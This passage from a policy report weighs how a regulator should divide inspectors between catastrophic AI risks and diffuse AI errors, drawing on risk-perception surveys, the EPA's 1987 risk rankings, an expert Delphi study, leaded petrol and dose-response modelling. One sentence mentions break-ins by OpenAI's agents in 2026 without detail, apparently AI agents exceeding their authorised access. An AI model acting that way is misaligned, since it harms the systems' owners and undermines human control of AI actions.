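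Perceived risk and benefit together accounted for 96.4% of the variation in value between the 71 statements, while likelihood had no significant relation to value. The question about value asked how good or bad a development would be *if it came true*, so people were right to leave out its probability. The result therefore doesn't show that people ignore probability when they judge AI.

The same team also compared the public with 119 academic AI experts in *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024). The experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. They also gave risk less weight when judging overall value, about a third of the weight they gave benefit, compared with about half for the public.

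Neither study included questions about dread, control or scientific knowledge, so their results can't show where AI falls on Slovic's two dimensions. His definitions suggest that different AI failures might fall in different places, so AI shouldn't be treated as a single point. A model that helps someone release a pathogen would probably score high on dread because many people could die from a risk they have no control over. An AI tool that misreads benefits forms would probably score low on dread and high on unknown risk because its errors are new, hard to see and slow to show their effects.

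Surveys suggest that Americans worry about everyday AI failures, not only disasters. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts in 2024. Among the adults, 51% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of the experts. But the two groups were about equally worried about some everyday failures. Two-thirds of the adults and 70% of the experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. In addition, 55% of the adults and 57% of the experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

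Such worries aren't always a sign of ignorance. Brauner and colleagues cite research by Lee and colleagues (2024) in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT tended to see greater risks in AI.

All these surveys predate the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026, and fears may have changed since. Answers also depend heavily on wording. In one experiment described in *Facts vs. Fears*, people asked directly for the death rate from influenza put it at 393 per 100,000 cases. Others were told that 80 million people catch it in a year and asked how many die, and their answers implied a rate of 6 per 100,000. An agency that reassigned its inspectors whenever poll results changed could end up responding only to a change in how the questions were worded.

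### Averages and individuals

Critics of the psychometric method argue that it explains much less than its best-known results suggest. In *Factors in Risk Perception*, Sjöberg (2000) estimated that it explains only about 20% of the variation in raw data, and found that it explained considerably more with an added factor for how "unnatural" a risk seems.

The 20% and Brauner's 96.4% are less contradictory than they look, because averaging removes differences between people. Suppose dread and perceived risk would match perfectly without personal quirks, but everyone's ratings vary randomly enough that dread explains only 20% of the variation in individual ratings of risk. If the same ratings were averaged across 76 people for each hazard, the quirks would mostly cancel out, and dread would explain about 97% of the variation in the averages.

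The founders of the method found a similar drop in their data. Perceived risk correlated at 0.81 with the wish to reduce the risk when they compared the average ratings of 30 hazards, but at 0.43 on average when they compared the 95 people's ratings of one hazard at a time. For catastrophic potential, the latter correlation was only 0.11, partly because nearly everyone agreed that things like bicycles can't cause a catastrophe.

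That comparison replaces averages with individuals, and differences between hazards with differences between people. *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, a study in Santiago, Chile, separated the two changes and found that each reduces the method's explanatory power.

A regulator choosing between hazards could reasonably use averages, because it has to serve everyone. But an average can hide the concerns of the people most affected. If the 5% of people who claim a benefit rate the danger of wrong refusals at 9 out of 10, and everyone else rates it at 2, the average is 2.35. A regulator who saw only that number would think hardly anyone was worried.

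The high correlations also leave cause and effect unclear. People who dislike a technology may rate it as risky, useless, uncontrollable and dreadful, and people who like it may do the opposite. The correlations would then reflect a general attitude, and a regulator who made the technology more controllable might find that nobody felt any safer.

### Whether warnings of extinction distract people

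Some critics say that warnings of extinction draw attention away from the harm AI does now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society, or stressed its benefits. They then asked how concerned people were about different risks.

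The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms, which consistently worried them much more than extinction did. This counts against the strongest form of the criticism, and against the simple prediction from the psychometric studies that dread will always displace concern about everyday harms.

The experiments can't show how warnings affect budgets. People can become more worried about one harm and stay just as worried about another, but an agency with 100 inspectors has to shrink one team to enlarge another. Suppose a minister divides inspectors in proportion to public concern, and the public rates both catastrophe and everyday errors at 8 out of 10, so each gets 50 inspectors. If headlines raise concern about catastrophe to 9 and concern about everyday errors stays at 8, the split becomes 53 to 47, and the team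 working on everyday errors loses three inspectors.

The experiments also measured reactions to only a few headlines, whereas journalists and legislators may read such warnings for years. A better test of the effect on priorities would have participants divide a fixed number of inspectors between catastrophes and small errors before and after reading the headlines, and would include some officials who make such decisions.

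### Dread as error and as information

Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar whose view of maximin came up earlier, argues that much dread is a mistake about probability. When an outcome is vivid enough, people respond to how bad it is and stop noticing how unlikely it is. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, published in 2001. The typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was losing $20, the amounts were $1 and $18. Probability affected what people would pay much less for the shock than for the money.

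Sunstein also doubts that labels such as "involuntary" are very informative. People tend to call the risk of flying involuntary and the risk of driving voluntary, although they choose both. He thinks the label often reflects how hard a risk is to avoid, which an analyst could measure directly. He wants agencies to use cost-benefit analysis as a check on public alarm, but he thinks they shouldn't ignore the alarm, because fear is unpleasant in itself and can lead people to harm themselves in other ways.

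Slovic agrees that people misjudge probabilities, but he wrote in 1987 that there is "wisdom as well as error" in public attitudes. He argued that people who object to a risk because others imposed it on them, or because it benefits someone else, have a fair point that a count of deaths leaves out. Fischhoff adds in *Risk* that few disputes about risk are only about its size. Many are also about who benefits and who has power, and cost-benefit analysts seldom remind readers that their totals ignore who bears the costs.

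Peter Sandman, a consultant on risk communication, calls expected deaths the "hazard" and everything else that upsets people the "outrage". His 1987 article *Risk Communication* gives an example very close to the choice between diffuse errors and acute catastrophe. One hazard kills 50 anonymous people a year across the country. Another has a 1-in-10 chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people in the next decade. Both have an expected toll of 50 deaths a year, but Sandman thinks people would probably accept the first and certainly not the second.

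His example combines two differences, however. The deaths in the second case come all at once, and they fall on neighbours who bear the whole risk for everyone else. If the disaster were equally likely to strike any neighbourhood in the country, the complaint about fairness would mostly disappear, leaving only the objection to deaths happening together.

This matters for AI because the most catastrophic risks are often not the most unfair. A pathogen released with a model's help would threaten nearly everyone, including the model's developers. A faulty benefits tool harms poorer people who never agreed to its use, while the office using it keeps the savings. If public fear deserves attention because it reflects concerns about consent, control and fairness, those concerns often favour work on everyday errors. The part of dread that favours work on catastrophes is the fear of many deaths at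 once, which Sunstein has most reason to distrust.

An agency could include public concern openly by giving it a weight. Slovic and his co-authors describe an index that Fischhoff, Watson and Hope built to compare energy technologies. It multiplies a score for each kind of consequence by a weight and adds the results. Here is a simplified version for AI, with invented scores out of 100.

| | Rare catastrophe | Everyday errors |
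|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 50 | 50 |
| Dread | 90 | 10 |
| Unknown risk | 60 | 80 |

With weights of 0.5 for expected harm, 0.4 for dread and 0.1 for unknown risk, the catastrophe scores 67 and everyday errors score 37. Swapping the weights for dread and unknown risk gives both a score of 58. The paper that introduced the index says that choosing a definition of risk is a political act in which scientists have no special authority.

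The index would make the choice easier to see, but it could count some harms twice. If people dread a pathogen because they think it would kill millions, the expected harm already includes those deaths. The agency would have to ask why people feel the dread. A belief about the number of deaths belongs in the estimate of harm, where analysts can check it. An objection about consent needs something other than more inspectors, such as telling people that a model judged their case and letting them request a human review.

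Public concern is least useful for harms that people can't detect. If a benefits office that uses an AI tool started telling claimants how it made its decisions, complaints would probably rise even if the error rate fell. An agency that judged the tool by complaints alone would think it was getting worse.

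## Whether expert rankings should set priorities

An agency that can't rely on the public to notice a harm could ask its own experts how serious the harm is. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did this in 1986 and 1987, when about 75 of its managers and staff compared 31 environmental problems. In late 2025, researchers asked 272 AI experts to do something similar. Both groups estimated how large each risk was, but not how much another inspector could reduce it, which is what an agency most needs to know when it divides its staff.

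### How the EPA compared 31 problems

Morgenstern (1987), then director of the agency's policy analysis office, describes the project in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*. The organisers defined the 31 problems, such as pesticide residues on food and abandoned hazardous waste sites, to match the agency's programmes as far as they could. Four groups then spent about nine months comparing the problems, each judging one kind of risk: cancer, other illness, damage to ecosystems, or "welfare" effects such as damaged materials and poor visibility. Nobody decided which kind mattered most or added the four together.

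The groups counted only *residual risk*, the risk that remained under existing controls. They deliberately ignored the cost and difficulty of reducing each risk, whether people accepted it voluntarily, what benefits came with it, and whether the EPA had legal power over it. Leaving out cost and difficulty made the work more manageable. Morgenstern adds that it made the project less threatening to participants, because the results wouldn't translate directly into priorities.

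The cancer group published its estimates in an appendix to EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987). Some of them rested on very little data.

| Problem | Cancer rank | Estimated cases a year | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | 1 (tied) | 250 | Four substances out of more than 20,000 |
| Indoor radon | 1 (tied) | 5,000–20,000 | Exposure in homes |
| Pesticide residues on food | 3 | 6,000 | Seven known carcinogens, scaled up to 200 possible ones |
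| Abandoned hazardous waste sites | 8 | Just over 1,000 | 35 sites, scaled up to about 25,000 |
| Applying pesticides | 10 | 100 | Similar to the method for residues |

Workers' exposure tied with radon, although the group could count only 250 cases a year because it had figures for just four of the substances. The true total could be anywhere from little more than 250, if those four were by far the worst, to 1.25 million, if the rest were as dangerous. The group settled on a rank by discussion. Several members were very uneasy about numbering the problems at all, since they might not be able to tell neighbouring ranks apart. The group kept the numbers but also sorted the problems into five broad bands.

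### Effort that followed public concern

No problem ranked high on all four kinds of risk or low on all four. Radon and workers' exposure were serious for health but not for ecosystems, while global warming was serious for ecosystems but not for health. Problems that affect groundwater, including hazardous waste sites, ranked medium or low on every kind of risk.

Morgenstern set these results beside the agency's effort and recent opinion polls:

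| Problem | Experts' estimate of risk | EPA effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor air pollution | High | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High | Low | Low |
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |
| Accidental releases of toxic chemicals | High | Low | High |

He concluded that the EPA's priorities matched public opinion more closely than they matched its experts' estimates. He was comparing lists and gave no statistical measure of the match. Chemical accidents are an exception, since they worried both the public and the experts but got little of the agency's effort.

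A mismatch between risk and effort doesn't prove that an agency has made a mistake. Morgenstern points out that some risks, such as water pollution from factories and cities, looked low because the EPA had worked hard on them. If the agency had cut that work because of the ranking, the pollution might have come back. Hazardous waste, however, looked low-risk even though the agency had not spent years controlling it.

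A regulator would face the same difficulty with AI. If thieves have seldom stolen the weights of a powerful model, the danger may be small or the security good, and a ranking of residual risk would look the same either way.

### Opportunities as well as risks

In 1989 the EPA's new head, William Reilly, asked the agency's outside scientific advisers, the Science Advisory Board, to review the rankings. In *Reducing Risk* (1990), the board's committee of 39 experts praised the attempt but thought most of the 31 problems were too broad to rank with confidence. The list also mixed pollutants, sources of pollution and groups of people, so a single chemical could count under several headings. The health experts questioned whether anyone could rank health risks accurately with the data available.

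The committee sorted problems into groups instead of giving its own numbered ranking. It put four ecological problems in the highest group: habitat destruction, species loss, ozone depletion and climate change. All four affected very large areas and would take a long time to reverse, if they could be reversed at all. Oil spills went in the lowest group because ecosystems usually recover from them. The committee compared early action on long-lasting risks to an insurance premium, worth paying before the evidence was complete.

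Ord argues for putting AI catastrophes first because they can't be undone. The EPA's advisers applied the same reasoning to pollution, where most of the harms that were hardest to undo had built up slowly. Damage from a sudden AI failure may likewise be easier to repair than damage from a slow one, so a regulator has to ask whether people could repair the damage from each failure.

The first of the committee's ten recommendations was to direct effort towards "opportunities for the greatest risk reduction". EPA officials had similarly wanted the "biggest payoff", according to Illinois Municipal Review (1990), which meant considering how feasible and costly each solution was as well as how large the risk was.

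The committee was less clear in its fifth recommendation, on budgets. It urged the EPA to shift money towards the problems posing the greatest risks, but added that spending need not be exactly proportional to risk, because some risks are cheap to reduce. If the largest risk is also very expensive to reduce, an agency can't fully follow both recommendations.

The other recommendations included giving ecosystems as much weight as human health, preventing pollution instead of cleaning it up, and using market incentives and public information alongside regulation. A subcommittee listed 60 possible measures for 13 problems. It suggested judging each measure by how much risk it would remove, how likely it was to succeed, what it would cost, how quickly the agency could introduce and enforce it, and whether it would just move pollution from one place to another, such as from air to water.

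### Whether the money moved

Reilly wrote in the spring 1991 issue of EPA Journal, *Setting Environmental Priorities*, that the principle of reducing risk was already guiding the agency's budget decisions. He also thought Congress's recent strengthening of the Clean Air Act fit the new priorities.

In *Environmental Protection* (1991), Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), recommended that the EPA work with Congress to move resources from less severe risks to greater ones. GAO later closed the recommendation as "not implemented", though it accepted that the EPA had tried and said nobody could ever finish such a task. Even so, GAO repeated in *Management Issues Facing the Environmental Protection Agency* (1993) that the agency needed to set priorities among its programmes according to risk.

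Budget figures suggest that much of the mismatch persisted. *The Federal Budget and Environmental Priorities* (Teich, 1996) breaks down the EPA's $5.7 billion budget for 1995. Superfund, the programme that cleans up abandoned hazardous waste sites, received 23.2% of it. Air programmes received 9.7%, pesticides 1.6% and radiation 0.7%. Eight years earlier, the agency's experts had ranked abandoned waste sites as a medium or low risk and pesticides as a high one, but the agency was still spending about 14 times as much on the sites as on pesticides.

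Teich warns against treating budgets as a simple measure of priorities. Digging up contaminated soil costs far more than telling homeowners to test for radon, and other bodies may already be paying for some of the work. One year's budget also can't show how much the shares had changed since 1987. Some money may well have shifted, but the ranking didn't determine how the EPA spent its budget.

The law was one of the main obstacles. Morgenstern wrote that the EPA administered nine major statutes, many with detailed deadlines, and didn't have the resources to meet them all. Neither Congress nor residents who wanted the agency to clean up a nearby waste site accepted more important work as an excuse for missing a deadline. Staff in established programmes also had years of data to defend their budgets, while those starting work on a new problem had very little. An AI regulator whose statute defines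 risk by single large incidents would probably have similar trouble moving staff to small errors, whatever its experts thought.

### Values and victims behind a rank

An expert ranking of risks depends on judgements about what matters as well as on science, even when it looks purely scientific. Whether radon or global warming comes first depends partly on how much an agency values human health compared with ecosystems, which no toxicologist can settle. The EPA Science Advisory Board asked whether a risk to old people is more or less serious than the same risk to infants, and concluded that such values always would and should influence rankings. It wanted the public to help set priorities, both for that reason and because people often know things about local risks that experts don't.

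Totals can also hide who is in most danger. The EPA's cancer group ranked problems mainly by the number of cases across the whole population. Its 6,000 cases from pesticide residues, spread over about 240 million Americans, meant a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 40,000 per person. The 100 cases from applying pesticides were spread over far fewer people. If there were 400,000 of them (an invented figure), each would have had a yearly risk of 1 in 4,000, ten times as high. The cancer group noted where individual risks were very high, but considered estimating how many people faced them to be beyond the project's scope.

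Rose's prevention paradox is a reason to set priorities by the total number of cases, because the total shows where an agency could prevent the most. Fairness may be a reason to give priority to the people who apply the pesticides. An agency can see this conflict only if its experts report both the total and the risk to those people.

### Asking 272 experts about AI

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. It covered 24 kinds of AI risk, but each expert rated severity only for those they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

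For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). An expert who put 50 points on "substantial" (3), 35 on "severe" (4) and 15 on "catastrophic" (5) was estimating a 15% chance of catastrophe and an average severity of 3.65. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

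The experts did this twice. In the business-as-usual scenario, governments and organisations took no extra precautions specific to AI. In the other, they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigation |
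|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The average severities are almost identical and the intervals overlap, so the exact order means little. The intervals also show only how precisely the study measured its panel's average opinion, so the true chance of a catastrophe could lie well outside them.

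Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigation, five stayed above 10%. Three of these are in the table, and the other two were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). Both usually build up slowly, yet the panel rated them about as likely to cause catastrophe as weapons and cyberattacks.

Slow harms could score this highly because the severity scale, unlike the state laws, didn't require the harm to come from a single incident. The $600 million a year in small losses from the earlier example would come to $3 billion over five years, which counts as "severe". It would have to be about 33 times as large to reach the catastrophic level. The study therefore compares kinds of AI risk, several of which could cause enormous harm either suddenly or gradually, rather than comparing acute catastrophes with diffuse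 errors.

The panel ranked overreliance on AI and unsafe use, the category closest to accumulating small errors, only 20th by severity. But when Saeri and colleagues asked every expert, whatever their specialism, to name the three risks that concerned them most, it came eighth. The researchers suggest that experts may notice different risks outside their own field, or may care about something the severity scale missed.

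### How far to trust the panel

Experts who worry about AI may be more likely to join a study of AI risk. The researchers recruited through invitations, recommendations, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people they invited through the two channels they could track, 163 completed the survey. Suppose half of all qualified experts put a risk at 15% and the other half at 3%, for an average of 9%. If the more worried half were twice as likely to take part, the panel's average would be 11%, above the 10% line the study uses to summarise its results.

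Letting people rate only their own specialisms has a similar drawback. A misinformation researcher knows more about misinformation than most of the panel, but may have chosen the subject because it seemed especially dangerous. Because a different group rated each risk, some of the differences in ratings may also reflect differences between the raters.

The severity scale also treats some very different harms as equal. It puts a loss of $100 billion and a million deaths at the same level, which implies a value of $100,000 per life. US regulators typically use a figure of around $10 million. At that value, a 12% chance of a weapons catastrophe that killed a million people would carry a hundred times the expected harm of a 12% chance of an environmental catastrophe that cost $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that harms at the same level may not match, and suggest that permanent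 authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The scale also has a gap between severe and catastrophic, where a loss of $50 billion would fall.

Nobody has tested whether these experts are well calibrated, meaning that things they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Studies of long-range forecasting have found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts do. Saeri and colleagues say the panel's estimates are broadly within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. But a factor of ten is the difference between 12% and 1.2%, which could easily change how many inspectors a risk warrants.

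The panel's estimates can be roughly checked in September 2030. If 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic by then, assuming no new precautions, the expected number that do is at least 1.8. If none did, that would be only weak evidence against the estimates, because the risks overlap. A single cyberattack by a very capable model could count under two headings, so catastrophes might come in clusters or not at all.

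### Choosing where the next inspector goes

Suppose an agency has 20 inspectors protecting models from theft and 20 checking for wrongly refused benefit claims. The table gives invented figures, in millions of dollars, for the expected harm that would remain each year with different numbers of staff.

| Inspectors on the problem | Harm from stolen models | Harm from wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
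| 10 | 500 | 560 |
| 20 | 250 | 530 |
| 30 | 100 | 510 |

A ranking of residual risk puts wrong refusals, at $530 million, above theft, at $250 million. If the agency followed this ranking and moved ten inspectors from theft to refusals, harm from refusals would fall by $20 million, but harm from theft would rise by $250 million. The agency should instead move ten inspectors from refusals to theft, which would reduce total harm by $120 million.

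With different figures, the ranking could have given the right priorities. Morgenstern suspected it usually would when a large risk had received almost no attention, because the first steps against any problem tend to be the most cost-effective. He admitted he hadn't done the analysis to support this. The idea is plausible for AI, since the first few inspectors to examine benefits tools might quickly find a fault that fifty offices share. A ranking is probably most useful to a regulator for spotting large risks that nobody is working on.

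The ranking is much less useful for deciding what to cut. Morgenstern noted that the EPA's project covered what more the agency could achieve, but not what would be lost if it did less. A regulator needs separate evidence about the effects of cuts, especially for a risk that existing inspectors may be keeping low.

The two scenarios in the AI study come closer to measuring opportunities to reduce risk. Mitigation cut the estimated chance of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points for competition between developers or states and by about 7 for concentration of power, but nobody estimated what these reductions would cost. If the first took $1 billion and the second $100 million, the second would remove seven times as much risk per dollar. Saeri and colleagues described mitigation only briefly, so the experts may have imagined different policies. Risks with higher initial estimates also had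 more room to fall. The researchers suggest a separate Delphi study of how effective and practical particular measures are.

Before moving staff, an agency could ask each team what it would do with ten more inspectors and what would go wrong with ten fewer. It could then try a small staffing change for six months. To measure wrong refusals, it could recheck random claims from before and after the change and compare the results. Model thefts are too rare to measure that way, so it would have to stage break-ins and count how many the inspectors caught.

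## What pollution control shows about small repeated exposures

Pollution regulators have spent more than fifty years on harm that, like the harm from diffuse AI errors, builds up slowly from many small sources. Until the late 1960s, American agencies mostly dealt with acute poisoning, which makes people ill within days or weeks. That focus later changed, though for leaded petrol the change took half a century. The 2026 essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* attributes the change to chemists becoming able to detect pollutants at a few parts per billion, and to toxicologists beginning to suspect that doses long considered safe could cause cancer or affect children's development.

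### Leaded petrol

In 1921, engineers at General Motors discovered that a little tetraethyl lead in petrol stopped car engines from knocking. In October 1924, five workers making the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died, some after hallucinations and convulsions, and dozens more fell ill. Several cities and states banned the fuel, and its maker suspended sales the next year.

The US Surgeon General appointed a committee, which examined 252 people, mostly drivers and garage workers. It found no clear lead poisoning from leaded gasoline after up to about two years of exposure, and in 1926 it saw no good reason for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause less obvious chronic disease, and asked for the research to continue. Sales resumed. Manufacturers reduced acute poisoning by making their plants safer, while drivers spread lead along busy roads across the country.

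For the next four decades, lead and car companies paid for most American research on the subject. Robert Kehoe, a physician who advised the additive's maker, found lead even in Mexican villagers who had little contact with cars but ate from lead-glazed pottery. He concluded that some lead in the body was natural, that people excreted it about as fast as they took it in, and that it poisoned nobody below a threshold of about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood.

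The geochemist Clair Patterson, who had dated the Earth using lead in meteorites and had found stray lead contaminating everything in his laboratory, disputed that this lead was natural. In a 1965 article, *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man*, he estimated that Americans typically had about 20 micrograms per decilitre in their blood, roughly a hundred times the natural amount. Kehoe had therefore been comparing contaminated people with other contaminated people. Patterson and his colleagues later found about 200 times as much lead in recent Greenland snow as in ice from 800 BC.

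In *Why Cumulative Environmental Problems Are Difficult and Implications for Law*, Nelson (2025) calls this kind of mistake a *shifting baseline*. People take the conditions they grew up with as normal, so they come to tolerate a slow decline without noticing it. Patterson needed old ice because nobody alive in 1965 had lived in a world without industrial lead.

Patterson showed that the lead was unnatural, but he couldn't show that it harmed people with no symptoms. The psychiatrist Herbert Needleman did that by collecting baby teeth, which store lead for years, from schoolchildren near Boston. In 1979 he and his colleagues reported that 58 children with high levels of lead in their teeth scored about four points lower on IQ tests than 100 children with low levels, after adjusting for factors such as parents' education and IQ. None of the children had been diagnosed with lead poisoning.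 Teachers also rated the children with more lead as more distractible. Critics said poverty might explain the gap, and two psychologists who had testified for lead companies later accused Needleman of misconduct. A university hearing board cleared him in 1992, and studies in other countries found similar effects.

The phase-down of leaded petrol began before Needleman published. Lead ruins catalytic converters, so carmakers needed unleaded petrol for most new cars from 1975. For health reasons, the EPA also ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol. The additive's maker sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court ruled for the EPA, five to four. The law let the agency restrict a fuel that "will endanger" public health, and the majority held that the agency could act on a significant risk without first proving harm. By 1986 the limit for leaded petrol was 0.1 grams of lead a gallon, compared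 with more than 2 grams in a typical gallon around 1970. A full ban for road vehicles followed in 1996.

National health surveys recorded what happened to people's blood.

| Survey | Average blood lead, ages 1 to 74 (micrograms per decilitre) | Children aged 1 to 5 with 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–80 | 12.8 | 88% |
| 1988–91 | 2.8 | 9% |

Between 1976 and 1980, the average blood lead level in the United States dropped by 37%, closely following the amount of lead that refiners put in petrol. Manufacturers also stopped soldering food cans with lead in these years, so petrol doesn't explain the whole drop.

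Several things had delayed action. The companies that sold lead paid for the research, and officials asked critics to prove harm instead of asking the companies to prove safety. The factory deaths of 1924 had made headlines within days, but a child who lost four IQ points looked like any other child, and no parent could trace the loss to traffic. The government also did not regularly measure blood lead nationwide until 1976, fifty years after the committee asked for more research.

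### How the shape of the curve changes the death toll

Kehoe and his critics disagreed about the *dose-response curve*, which relates the amount of exposure to the amount of harm. Researchers can usually measure this curve at high doses, but at low doses they mostly have to assume its shape, and that assumption can affect their estimate of harm more than all their data do.

Radiation is a good example. Doses are measured in *rem*, and nuclear workers in the United States may receive up to 5 rem a year. Suppose that 10 rem adds half a percentage point to someone's lifetime chance of dying of cancer, and that 10 million people each receive 0.1 rem. All five curves in the table give this same risk at 10 rem. The numbers are invented, although the one for the linear curve is close to what radiation agencies use.

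| Shape of the curve | How the added risk changes with the dose | Estimated deaths at 0.1 rem |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | In proportion to the dose | 500 |
| Threshold | Zero up to 1 rem, then rising steadily | 0 |
| Bending upwards | With the square of the dose | 5 |
| Steepest at low doses | With the square root of the dose | 5,000 |
| Non-monotone | Slightly protective below 1 rem, harmful above it | 50 fewer than with no radiation |

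A *non-monotone* curve changes direction, so more exposure doesn't always mean more harm. For example, people can fall ill from too little of a vitamin or too much. The claim that low doses of radiation protect people is called *hormesis*.

Counting deaths would rarely settle which curve is right. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission discusses this problem in a 2026 proposal to rewrite its radiation rules. According to a figure it cites, about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway. If researchers compared 10 million exposed people with 10 million unexposed people, they would expect about 2 million of these deaths in each group, and chance alone would typically make the totals differ by about 1,800. An extra 500 deaths would be too few to distinguish from chance. An extra 5,000 might stand out, but slightly more smoking in one group could produce the same gap.

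Since the 1950s, radiation protection has relied on the *linear no-threshold* model, which assumes that risk is proportional to dose down to zero. Among survivors of the atomic bombs, cancer risk rises roughly in proportion to dose above about 10 rem, and the model extrapolates that line to lower doses. For other injuries, such as radiation burns, the NRC uses thresholds because researchers have found doses below which those injuries don't occur. Regulators can therefore need different dose-response curves for different harms from the same hazard.

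The linear model can understate the harm from small exposures, though people often call it cautious. In 2005, Lanphear and colleagues pooled data on 1,333 children and found that a rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per deciliter was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, while a further rise from 10 to 20 was associated with a loss of only 1.9. A straight line based on heavily exposed children would have understated the harm to other children, and Kehoe's threshold would have understated it even more.

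The dose-response curve also determines whether spreading a hazard across more people makes it safer. Under the linear model, giving 10 million people 0.1 rem each causes the same 500 deaths as giving 100,000 people 10 rem each. If doses below a threshold of 1 rem were harmless, giving 10 million people 0.1 rem each would cause no deaths.

The earlier formula for aggregate harm, N × p × h, is linear in this sense because it uses the same average harm for every error, however many a person has already suffered. Suppose a family can cope with one missed benefit payment but loses its home after three. If an AI tool causes 300 missed payments, no family loses its home when 300 families miss one each, but 100 families do when they miss three each. An agency that counted only missed payments would record 300 in both cases.

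A population may have no safe level of exposure even if every person in it has a threshold. Suppose people's thresholds are spread evenly from zero to 10 units. Each extra unit then pushes another tenth of the population past their threshold, so the share of people past their threshold rises in a straight line up to 10 units.

### Separating the size of a risk from the decision to accept it

By the early 1980s, federal agencies were getting very different risk estimates from the same studies because they assumed different curves relating dose to risk. Industry and public interest groups both sued. The Delaney Clause of 1958 was stricter. It banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, at any dose, so officials could not approve one even if they thought the risk was tiny.

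Congress arranged for the National Research Council to study the problem. The Council's 1983 report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, known as the Red Book, divided risk assessment into four steps. The table applies them to an imaginary solvent in drinking water.

| Step | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Whether the substance can cause harm | The solvent causes liver cancer in rats |
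| Dose-response assessment | How much harm each dose causes | One extra cancer per 100,000 people who drink one unit a day for life |
| Exposure assessment | Who receives how much | 2 million people drink half a unit a day |
| Risk characterisation | The total, and how uncertain it is | About 10 cancers, or none if there is a threshold at one unit |

The committee called everything after that *risk management*. Whether ten cancers justify a $50 million treatment plant depends on what else the money could buy and who would pay. If officials mix the two tasks, someone who wants to avoid building the plant can choose the threshold curve, report zero cancers and present the result as science, and someone who wants the plant can do the same with a curve that predicts cancers.

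The committee accepted that assessors can't avoid assumptions. It wanted agencies to write down their *defaults*, the assumptions they use when they lack data, and to apply them consistently. It didn't want a separate body to take over the assessments, because assessors need to know what decision their work is for.

The separation can never be complete, because choosing a default involves judging which mistake is worse. Assuming a linear curve will sometimes make companies pay to remove a harmless exposure, and assuming a threshold will sometimes leave a harmful one in place. But people can object to a written default, whereas an assumption made within one assessment may go unnoticed for years.

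*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recounts a more basic objection from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. He thought risk assessment made something that can't be precise look precise, and that agencies could always postpone action while they refined their numbers. The history of leaded petrol partly supports him. The EPA ordered cuts in lead before it had a good estimate of how many IQ points they would save, and it would have lost in court if the judges had insisted on one.

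### Adding exposures together

The Red Book's steps start with one substance, but people are exposed to many at once. Congress addressed this for pesticides in the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which requires the EPA to add up a person's exposure to a pesticide from food, water and home use. The agency must also consider the combined effect of pesticides that share a *common mechanism of toxicity*, meaning they do the same kind of damage in the same way.

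The EPA started with organophosphates, insecticides that block an enzyme nerves need to work. It converted the dose of each one into an equivalent dose of one reference chemical, then added the results. Suppose pesticide A is safe up to 10 units a day, B is half as potent as A, and C is a tenth as potent as A.

| Pesticide | Daily dose | Share of its own safe level | Equivalent dose of A |
|---|---|---|---|
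| A | 4 | 40% | 4 |
| B | 6 | 30% | 3 |
| C | 40 | 40% | 4 |
| Total | | | 11 |

Each of the three pesticides would easily pass a review on its own, but together they exceed the safe level of 10. The EPA could bring the total under the limit by restricting whichever one is cheapest for farmers to replace.

The same law removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and replaced zero tolerance with a standard of "reasonable certainty" of no harm. It also required the EPA to apply an extra tenfold margin of safety for infants and children unless reliable data supported a different one. A manufacturer that wanted a smaller margin therefore had a reason to produce the data, whereas the makers of leaded petrol had benefited from every year without clear evidence.

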